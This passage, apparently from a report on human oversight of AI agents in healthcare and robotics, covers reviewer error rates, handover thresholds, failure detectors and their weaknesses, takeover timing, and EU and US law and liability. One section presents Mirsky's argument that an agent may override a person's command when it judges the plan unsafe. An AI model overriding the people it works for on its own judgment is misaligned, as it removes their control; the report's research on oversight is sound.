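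As the agent improves, reviewers have to catch a larger share of its errors to do better than the agent alone. Once it is right 97% of the time, reviewers who still spoil 1% of its correct work have to catch more than 32% of its errors. Less skilled reviewers may also override the agent less often, which partly compensates because they spoil less of its correct work. But a hospital that tracks only overrides might mistake the drop in overrides for a better agent.

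Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly work or train in simulation with the AI switched off, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. They also recommend separate audits of performance with and without the AI. Both seem sensible, although no trial has yet shown how much practice is enough. New professionals need more attention than experienced ones because they may never acquire the skill.

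### Three ways to divide the work

In the arrangements discussed so far, the reviewer looks at every case after seeing the agent's answer. A hospital could instead have people review only the cases where the agent is most likely to be wrong, or have a person and the agent decide separately. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on.

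Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and reviewers again have a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 1%.

| Arrangement | Errors left | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 | None |
| Review of every case | About 40 | 1,000 reviews |
| Review of the 200 riskiest cases, which contain 35 of the errors | About 38 | 200 reviews |
| Independent decisions, with a third party to settle disagreements | About 33 | 1,000 full decisions and 140 disagreements |

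Reviewing only the riskiest cases takes a fifth of the work of reviewing everything and does slightly better, because reviewers have fewer chances to change correct decisions to wrong ones. If they used the time saved to raise their catch rate to 60%, only about 31 errors would remain. But this depends on knowing which cases are likely to contain errors. If the 200 cases contained only ten errors, as a random selection would, about 48 would remain. The other 15 errors in the example also reach patients without review, so cases should be chosen by the severity of a possible error as well as its likelihood, as with approval gates. The Swedish trial used a cautious version of this approach, in which the AI decided which mammograms a second radiologist would read, but a person still read every one.

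For independent decisions, the example assumes that the professional is right 90% of the time and that the two make unrelated errors. They then disagree in 140 cases and are both wrong in five. If a third party picks the right answer in 80% of the disagreements, 28 of those cases are still wrong, which brings the total to 33 errors. Always siding with the agent would be right in 68% of disagreements, so a third party who does worse than that leaves more errors than the agent would make alone. Everett and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a clinician and an AI gave separate opinions, followed by an AI-written comparison of the two. The pair did no better than the AI alone.

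Unrelated errors are also an optimistic assumption, because people and models tend to find the same cases hard. In the September comparison, Doctorina and Kimi, the best general-purpose model, were wrong together in 15 of 150 cases, compared with about six if their errors had been unrelated. A person's errors may overlap less with a model's than two models' errors do with each other, but a hospital should measure the overlap before paying for both a person and a model to make every decision.

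Having the professional and the agent decide independently is best kept for a few choices with severe and irreversible consequences. In surgery, for example, a surgeon and a robot could each propose a cutting line before seeing the other's.

### A trial with all three arrangements

To settle the question, a trial would have to compare professionals alone, the agent alone and the two together on real patients. It could begin with prescription renewals for low-risk drugs, where an agent-only group is easier to justify than in surgery. In both groups that use the agent, it would pass unusual cases to a physician. Each professional would stay in one group throughout, so that regular use of AI could not weaken the performance of those working alone.

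The main outcome should be harm to patients, weighted by severity, with accuracy and cost as secondary measures. The trial should run for at least two years. Every few months, reviewers should do some cases without the agent and face some planted errors, so that the researchers can see whether the reviewers are losing skill or catching fewer errors.

Such a trial would have to be large. If harm were as rare as treatment failure was in Kenya, the trial would need about 10,800 patients per group, or 32,400 across the three groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and even a weak correlation of 0.01 would nearly double the total, to about 62,000. The Kenyan researchers estimate that studying rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

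If the pair caused clearly less harm than the agent alone, and still did so in the second year, hospitals would have good reason to keep a professional on every case of that kind. If the agent alone did as well as the pair, hospitals could move those professionals to the cases the agent hands over. If the pair did better at first but later lost that advantage, hospitals would have to choose between paying for professionals to practise regularly without the agent and giving up routine review.

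## Whether control can be handed back in time

A handover is the transfer of control or of a decision from the agent to a person. It works only if the agent recognises that it should stop and the person can then understand the situation and act before harm occurs. If a surgeon needs ten seconds to take over and the patient will be harmed in five, the request for help comes too late, even if the agent was right to ask.

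### How an agent can decide to stop

The simplest signal is the agent's confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A hospital can then set a deferral threshold, beyond which the agent passes the case to a person. If a wrong action does k times as much harm as an unnecessary handover, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of being wrong is above

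1 / (1 + k)

If k is 4, the agent hands over control when its confidence is below 80%. If k is 99, it hands over below 99%. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every case makes the threshold useless, because it would never hand over when k is 4 and always hand over when k is 99.

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold without trusting the confidence figures themselves. It uses past cases to decide how many options the agent has to keep open. In one version described by Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, each past case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose a hospital has nine past metformin decisions with these scores:

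0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85

The hospital wants the agent's options to include the right one at least 80% of the time. The method takes the eighth-lowest score (80% of 9 + 1), which is 0.60, so the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.40. For one new patient, the agent gives 0.75 to halving the dose, 0.15 to keeping it and 0.10 to stopping the drug. Only halving reaches 0.40, so the agent can propose it. For another patient, the agent gives 0.48 to halving and 0.42 to stopping. Both reach 0.40, so the agent asks a physician.

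The 80% is an average over all patients, including those the agent hands over. If two options remain in half of the cases and always include the right one, the average reaches 80% even if the single option left in the other half is right only 60% of the time. The guarantee also holds only if new patients resemble past ones.

Machcha and colleagues tested older models on medical exam questions. Adding "abstain" as an answer option generally made the models more uncertain and more likely to abstain. Removing key facts from the question had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the models responded more to the answer options than to the missing facts.

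### Whether medical models ask, abstain or escalate

Current models often detect that information is missing, but not reliably. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. AI judges from other companies found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if nothing were missing in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. GPT-5.5's rate fell to 14% when it judged its own answers. Two independent clinicians were mostly stricter than the AI judges, approving 52% and 70% of a sample of answers, compared with 66–84% for the judges. Some of the shortened messages were still answerable, so a confident answer was not always a mistake.

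Giving a model a longer patient record can make it less likely to decline questions it cannot answer. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions that could not be answered from the available information. The models correctly declined 88–99% of the time when given only the latest visit, and only 70–91% of the time when given the full record.

An agent in a clinic must also call a person when a case requires it. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 400 artificial episodes, some with conflicting sources or a late warning sign. The best model made the right decision in 97% of the straightforward episodes but missed 32% of the required escalations. The worst missed 97% of the required escalations. The models' average confidence was between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and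 wrong decisions. A threshold based on confidence alone changed none of their decisions.

Simple text rules that searched for contradictions, missing facts and warning signs cut missed escalations to 12–24%. But the rules matched none of 30 reworded versions of their trigger phrases, and a pattern meant to detect a numb arm matched "pharmacy, lot number". One author decided which actions counted as correct. Larger models would probably do better.

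Larger models recognise most emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, report that the chatbots recommended immediate assessment in 392 of 415 emergency trials and stated high confidence in all 23 trials where they did not. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, found that six newer models recognised 93–100% of emergencies, although 3.1% of all their responses contained a dangerous error. Results were worse for breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

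*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses about patients who needed an emergency department. The 64 responses covered only two illnesses, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such error in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

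In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same emergency cases to six other models. The error rate was 17% in the original multiple-choice format and 50% when the models answered in their own words, but every free-text "error" recommended same-day care. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often such systems miss emergencies. The asthma answers are still troubling, because ChatGPT Health identified an early sign of respiratory failure and then explained it away.

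Some alerts that look like false alarms are correct. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent that reviews readings from patients at home. Two physicians re-examined the 17 cases where the agent had rated the danger far higher than most clinicians had, and upheld 88–94% of its escalations. Clinicians had originally dismissed nine of the 17 as not an issue. A hospital that adjusts an agent to match its clinicians' usual judgment could therefore lose some of the agent's most useful warnings.

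### Whether robots detect their own failures

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that uses the internal activity of a robot's vision-language-action model to produce a failure score at every step. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot can stop or call a person. In simulation, on tasks the network had not trained on, the better version gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

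SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs, so that no more than a chosen share of them, such as 10%, trigger a false alarm. This does not guarantee that it will detect any particular share of failures, because a detector that never raised an alarm would also stay within the limit.

The alarm also has to come early enough. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) labelled when each simulated run went wrong, for instance when the gripper missed an object or the arm got stuck. With the π0 model, a detector trained partly on these labels was much better at recognising failing moments. At its most accurate setting, its alarms came on average before the failure began, though some may still have come too late. With OpenVLA, one version of the detector was no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones in new tasks.

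Confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar cases, where a handover matters most. A model's scores depend on what it has learned, so it may process a strange scene much like the nearest familiar one and report high confidence. An alarm threshold set on familiar runs may then be unsuitable. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested failure detection on a real robot arm under changes such as clutter, new objects and different lighting. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct. The detector SAFE scored 0.41 with the model π0. Adding altered scenes and reworded commands to its training and calibration raised this to 0.54, but an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With another model, π0-FAST, the improved detector did slightly better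 than constant alarms (0.81 against 0.77).

Some conditions, such as a blocked camera or, in Utah's pilot, conflicting prescription information, should therefore always make the agent stop, regardless of the model's confidence.

### The time budget

Once something goes wrong, a handover succeeds only if

detection + understanding + action < time to harm

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how different the budgets can be:

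| | Bleeding vessel | Industrial arm half a metre from a person | Prescription awaiting dispensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 minute |
| Understanding | 5 seconds | 1 second | 40 minutes, mostly waiting for a free physician |
| Action | 2 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Total | 9 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Time to harm | 10 seconds, until blood hides the vessel | 0.2 seconds, if both move towards each other | 60 minutes |

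The surgeon takes back control with one second to spare. A supervisor cannot stop the industrial arm in time to save the person near it, so the stop has to be automatic. The prescription seems safe, but if the wait for a physician grows to 108 minutes, as in the busier review queue described earlier, the patient gets the wrong tablets before anyone reviews the prescription. The pharmacy should therefore hold a questioned prescription until somebody answers. The answer still has a deadline, because the patient may run out of tablets.

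Few published studies appear to measure how long surgeons take to understand a scene and take over from an autonomous robot. The time the robot takes to switch control is easier to measure. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports a live-pig experiment with 101 uses of a pedal that connects or disconnects the surgeon's controls, each of which took effect within 0.2 seconds. Surgeons probably need much longer than that to understand what has happened.

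How quickly a person can take back control depends on what they were doing before and on the message that comes with the handover. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including the original goal, what the agent has done and tried, why it stopped, the saved state of the work and a suggested next step. A physician with five minutes can use all of this, but a surgeon with five seconds needs a message more like "left gripper is holding the vessel", and the rest should already be on the screen before the alarm.

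The agent's reasoning also takes up some of the time available to hand back control. Wang and colleagues suggest that a surgical co-pilot should reason at length only when the situation is risky or ambiguous, which saves computing. But sudden bleeding is both risky and urgent, so a robot built this way would need a fast protective response that doesn't wait for the reasoning to finish.

### How far a robot must stay from a person

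For robots that share a workspace with people, engineers can turn the time budget into a distance. In simplified form, the robot must begin to stop while the person is still at least this far away:

S = v_person × (t_reaction + t_stopping) + v_robot × t_reaction + braking distance

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot another 0.3 seconds to stop, during which it travels 0.15 metres. The distance is then

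1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

This calculation has the same core terms as the rule in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots. The International Organization for Standardization brought that material into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The full rule adds margins for how far a hand can reach past a sensor before the sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If these margins total 0.3 metres, the required distance rises from 0.89 to 1.19 metres, so the 0.89 metres is too short for a factory to use as it stands.

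The person's own movement accounts for 0.64 of the 0.89 metres, so a short stopping time matters even for a slow robot. If a supervisor with a one-second reaction time had to notice the danger and press a button, the required distance would grow to 3.23 metres. A robot that moves at 0.25 metres a second and stops in 0.1 seconds would need only about 0.36 metres before margins are added.

The rule helps little inside a patient, because a surgical robot has to touch tissue to operate. Speed caps and forbidden regions can limit the damage it does, but they don't specify what it should do after it stops.

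### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped industrial arm is usually safe unless it has pinned someone, but a surgical robot may stop while it is holding a vessel closed or pulling on tissue that moves with every breath. Wang and colleagues describe how a robot might control bleeding by steadying the tissue with one instrument while sealing the vessel with another. If the robot stops halfway, the surgeon has to take over both tasks at once, possibly with no view of the vessel.

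A surgical robot therefore needs a safe holding state, which is a condition it can stay in without causing new harm while a person takes over. The right one depends on what the instrument is doing:

| Task when the robot stops | Dangerous response | Safer holding state |
|---|---|---|
| Gripping a bleeding vessel | The jaws open when the power fails | The jaws stay closed until the surgeon releases them |
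| Pulling tissue aside | The arm goes rigid, and breathing tears the tissue | The arm keeps a light pull and gives way as the tissue moves |
| Cutting with heat | The tip stays hot against the tissue | The heat switches off and the tip moves clear |
| Closing scissors on tissue | The blades complete the cut | The blades stop where they are |

The camera should keep working in all four cases, and the surgeon needs to see what each instrument is holding and how tightly. Staff also need a way to release and withdraw the instruments by hand if the power is off. Even a good holding state has a time limit, since a clamp that stops bleeding may also cut off blood to healthy tissue.

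The pig operation shows why engineers should measure whether an instrument holds still. The surgeon sometimes disconnected the right-hand controls to reposition that hand. The instrument moved less than a millimetre in 42 of 46 such releases, but between 2.6 and 17.8 millimetres in the other four. Later, both instrument tips froze for 3.7 minutes because of a fault on the patient's side of the system, although the console was still sending commands. That delay could be harmless if the instruments are holding nothing, but it is far too long if a vessel is bleeding.

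Clinical software can also stop at an unsafe point. If a medication agent cancels a patient's old drug and then hands over control before ordering the new one, the patient may get neither. The hospital should make linked changes take effect together or not at all.

### When the agent should refuse

Sometimes the person is wrong and the agent has the better information. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, compares this to a guide dog that refuses to cross a road when its handler has not noticed a car. An agent would need to do five things:

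1. Keep a standing goal, such as the patient's safety.
2. Interpret the immediate command.
3. Infer the plan behind it.
4. Check whether the plan conflicts with either the command's purpose or the standing goal.
5. If it does, ask a question, propose an alternative or, if necessary, override the command.

If a surgeon tells a robot to cut along a line that crosses an unclipped duct, the robot could hold still, mark the duct on the screen and propose a different line. In one of Mirsky's own examples, a robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding. Mirsky argues for such interventions but reports no experiments, and accepts that they are riskier in surgery than in navigation, where goals and rules are clearer.

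A refusal to act is much easier to defend than an action against the person's wishes. Mirsky also gives the example of a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. The medical equivalent would be an agent that changes a dose the physician has just confirmed. An agent that declines to send the order and explains why leaves the physician free to order the drug another way. For an order such as a tenfold overdose of potassium, the hospital could require a second person's approval.

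The agent may also be wrong. During severe bleeding, a surgeon may have good reason to cut or clamp in a normally forbidden area, and trying to get the robot to allow it would use up the time available before the patient is harmed. The surgeon therefore needs a quick, deliberate way to overrule the robot, or at least to move its arm out of the way and continue by hand.

Clinical agents probably question too few requests. In Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues' *PatientAgentBench* (2026), agents talked with simulated patients and could book appointments or manage prescriptions. They often did what the patient asked without checking whether the problem was urgent. This is unsafe even when the agent carries out the request correctly, for example by booking a routine visit for someone who needs help that day. The weakest models met the standard for triage in 32% of conversations and the strongest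 in 88%.

### Tests that would settle the question

To test whether an agent recognizes when to hand over control, researchers should include cases unlike those used to set the handover threshold, such as patients from another hospital, uncommon drugs or a partly blocked camera. They should report missed and unnecessary handovers together, because an agent can eliminate missed handovers by always handing over, or unnecessary ones by never doing so.

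Researchers could measure takeover times by having surgeons supervise a robot in a realistic simulator where vessels bleed at unpredictable moments. The robot would sound an alarm in only some runs. The researchers would record when the problem began, when a person or the system detected it, when the surgeon took the first correct action and whether that prevented the harm. Some failures should come after a long period of faultless work, because Bainbridge's argument implies that takeovers will be slower and clumsier in those cases.

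The slowest responses matter more than the average. If surgeons take over in 7 seconds on average but one in ten needs 12 seconds, a 10-second limit is unsafe. Researchers would need 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of takeovers succeed, by the same calculation as for Utah's pilots.

For clinical software, a hospital could mix simulated cases that need escalation with the real cases in its queue, including at night and at weekends, and measure the time until a physician makes the right decision. If physicians regularly missed the deadline, the hospital would need more staff or a default that keeps the patient safe while the case waits. If surgeons regularly missed their deadline, the robot would need to respond automatically without them, and until it could, the surgeon should keep continuous control of that step.

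## What the law requires and who answers for harm

A patient may be hurt when a reviewer misses an error or a handover comes too late. Regulators set conditions that an agent must meet before and during use, and courts decide afterwards who pays for harm. Few of these rules were written with agents in mind, so lawyers mostly have to apply rules that predate them.

### What EU law will ask of overseers

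The EU's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. The rules on human oversight are in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

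- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

For a surgical robot, the last item amounts to requiring a safe holding state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider could choose supervision instead of approval gates. It is less clear whether an agent could comply without review of individual cases. The power to reverse an output "in any particular situation" seems to concern single cases, and a monthly audit would come too late for that. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people by biometric data, so it does not require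 this check for a warfarin dose.

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, such as hospitals. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the hospital decides how many cases each physician reviews per hour, which may matter more. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness alone is also a weak remedy, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in the Qazi trial.

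A surgical robot must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error and to consider users' training and working conditions. For robots outside medicine, the new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It is more concrete than Article 14 in that it in effect requires an operating envelope for machines with self-evolving control software, which must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the 2026 changes to the AI Act treat machinery as a special case. A surgical robot's duties and dates may therefore not apply to a warehouse robot.

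Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of these systems. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments are now in force. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates:

| Type of system | High-risk duties apply from |
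|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market. So a hospital that buys a surgical co-pilot today can't assume the system meets Article 14, though medical device law already applies to it.

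### When software is a medical device in the United States

The FDA regulates medical devices, but not every program a physician uses. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current version, from 29 January. Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

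1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a lab result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

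A surgical robot that interprets video fails the first condition. The medication agent is harder to classify. A single kidney result counts as medical information, and a ranked list of three options counts as a recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software for offering only one option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But an agent that itself changes the dose does more than recommend, and software that advises patients directly is a device.

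Under the fourth condition, the FDA leaves clinicians to check the software's reasoning if they can, and oversees the software itself if they can't. The agency recommends providing a plain-language account of the method and data, and showing missing or unexpected inputs in the output. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt from regulation, but software that predicts a cardiac event within 24 hours remains a device.

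The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for this approach, but software can meet the condition by enabling a review, even if reviewers miss errors. The agency says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Reviewers using an exempt product could therefore miss as many errors as the physicians in Biro's experiment did.

### Updates and agents

A manufacturer that expects to change a device after the FDA authorizes it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let a company retrain a robot's tissue-recognition model twice a year if each version does at least as well on a fixed set of videos and makes no new errors near arteries. Changes outside the plan that could significantly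 affect safety need a new review.

Changes that another company makes are harder to plan for. Many agents rely on an outside developer's language model, which may change without much notice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA still expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished product, and that the agency has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such changes.

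The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, is the agency's main recent statement on agents. It grades risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two of its examples: autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Proposed tests for agents include whether they recognise errors in their tools and stop for a human before taking irreversible actions.

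The FDA says its paper is not yet policy, or even draft guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Some agents may not be devices. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This makes some sense because rare failures often appear only after thousands of cases, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

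### Whether Utah can let an AI prescribe

In Utah's Doctronic pilot, an AI is due to renew prescriptions without a physician checking each one first. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a state waiver does not make this lawful. In the University of Illinois' *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, Gerke explains that Utah can waive only its own rules, which leaves two federal questions.

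One is whether the tool is a medical device. If so, it would normally need FDA authorization even for a pilot, and it does not appear to have had a review. The other is whether an AI may prescribe at all. Federal law requires a prescriber to authorize refills and describes this person as a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke takes to mean a licensed human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to prescribe under certain conditions, which suggests that current law does not. The three still accept that autonomous renewal may help in narrowly defined situations, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal and ethical?*

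The argument that Doctronic's tool is a device looks strong. Under the January guidance, even software that only advises patients is a device, and Doctronic's tool also makes decisions for them. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of the tool's process as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow", which makes it hard to argue that the tool merely handles paperwork.

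The argument about prescribers is less certain, because states decide whom to license. A state that licensed an AI could claim that the federal wording covered the AI. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* Utah, however, has granted waivers rather than licences, and federal law still applies. In its three newest agreements, the state promises only not to enforce certain state rules, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

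Utah's reply is mainly about jurisdiction. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, told Politico that Utah takes care of its own authority and that the FDA will "figure out what it's going to figure out". Doctronic's executives consider the AI to be part of medical practice, which states regulate, but would not tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Boyd may be right about the limits of his office's job, but his reply does not answer either federal question.

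The FDA has not answered them either, which lets the pilot continue but does not make it lawful. In January, the agency declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview. In July, a spokesperson said it had not authorized any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thinks the agency may defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or eventually require authorization.

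### One injury and four defendants

Suppose a surgical robot is about to cut the duct that drains the gallbladder. One company makes the robot, and another supplies the model that plans the cut. The model mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's duct, so the robot cuts the wrong one and the patient needs major repair surgery. In the United States, the patient could sue four parties.

The surgeon is liable for negligence if a reasonably careful surgeon would have acted differently and so prevented the injury. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that AI may change what counts as reasonable. If such robots became common and reliable, a surgeon who ignored a correct warning might look as careless as one who accepted a bad plan.

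The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be liable for its own conduct, such as training staff poorly or using the robot on patients who fall outside the robot's operating envelope.

The robot maker and the model's developer may be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of a known weakness. The robot maker cannot easily blame the developer, because the maker chose the model and sold the finished machine. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, as well as the surgeon.

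The case against each of them depends on how much control a human has. The last column is hypothetical because no hospital should run this operation without a surgeon today.

| Defendant | Surgeon approved the cutting line | Surgeon supervised the robot | No surgeon on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Liable if a careful surgeon would have spotted the wrong duct | Liable if a careful surgeon could have stopped the cut in time | None to sue |
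| Hospital | Liable for the surgeon's negligence, and for poor training | The same, and for giving the supervisor other duties | A main target, for choosing to operate this way |
| Model developer | Can argue that the surgeon had the final decision | Can argue this only if the surgeon had time to intervene | A main target, for the wrong plan |
| Robot maker | Liable if the display hid the error or the arm left the approved line | Liable if the stop control was too slow | A main target, for the finished machine |

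When a surgeon supervises a robot, the outcome of a case may depend on timing. If the robot finishes the cut 0.8 seconds after its first wrong movement and an attentive surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to stop it, a surgeon who was looking away did not cause the injury, because watching would not have prevented it. The robot's action log and the results of takeover tests would be important evidence of these times.

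The FDA's review route can also affect a manufacturer's liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims against makers of devices approved through the agency's strictest route. Most surgical robots go through an easier route that gives their makers much less protection. Sending more autonomous robots through the strictest route would make their review more thorough, but it might also make it harder for injured patients to sue the manufacturer.

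The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This should help patients sue developers, but national law still governs claims against surgeons.

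Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups of healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to shift more responsibility to developers, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is reasonable for a flaw in the model, but only the hospital can know that it gave one physician 300 reviews in an afternoon. According to Kallur, the AMA's October framework divides accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This principle is sensible but not binding. A draft bill in the US Senate would only have the government hold a public meeting on how to divide liability.

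### What insurance changes

Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid. Suppose a court awards $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the surgeon, 30% to the hospital and 50% to a start-up that supplied the model. If the start-up is bankrupt and uninsured, the patient loses $500,000 in states where each defendant pays only its own share. In some other states, the surgeon and hospital must pay the start-up's share.

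Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This gives patients someone to claim against when no physician made the decision. Insurance does not determine whether the AI may lawfully prescribe, and a policy may exclude some claims and cap payouts. Holland & Knight notes that Utah's three newest agreements do not shield the companies or their clinicians from liability, so they also have reason to carry insurance.

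Premiums can also pressure a company to be safe. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, one in 100 of those errors led to a successful claim, and each claim cost $500,000, claims would average $5 per renewal, more than the fee. But the insurer needs good data to estimate these rates, and a few hundred reviewed renewals are not enough. A low premium also would not prove that the system is safe, because in this example 99 out of 100 serious errors would cost the insurer nothing.

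### The overseer who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame and so protects the technology and its makers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on the operators and pilots.

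In Utah's acne pilot, each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The named clinician gives pharmacists and regulators someone to contact, but in the later stages may not see the prescription before the patient uses the cream. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the AMA worries unclear liability rules could leave physicians blamed for systems they cannot adequately oversee or override.

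Some named overseers do deserve blame. A physician who accepts payment for 300 reviews an hour, knowing that nobody could do them properly, is at fault, and so is the hospital or company that designed the job, probably more so. Elish's cases show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often courts would misplace it in medicine, where they seem to have decided few cases about AI agents so far.

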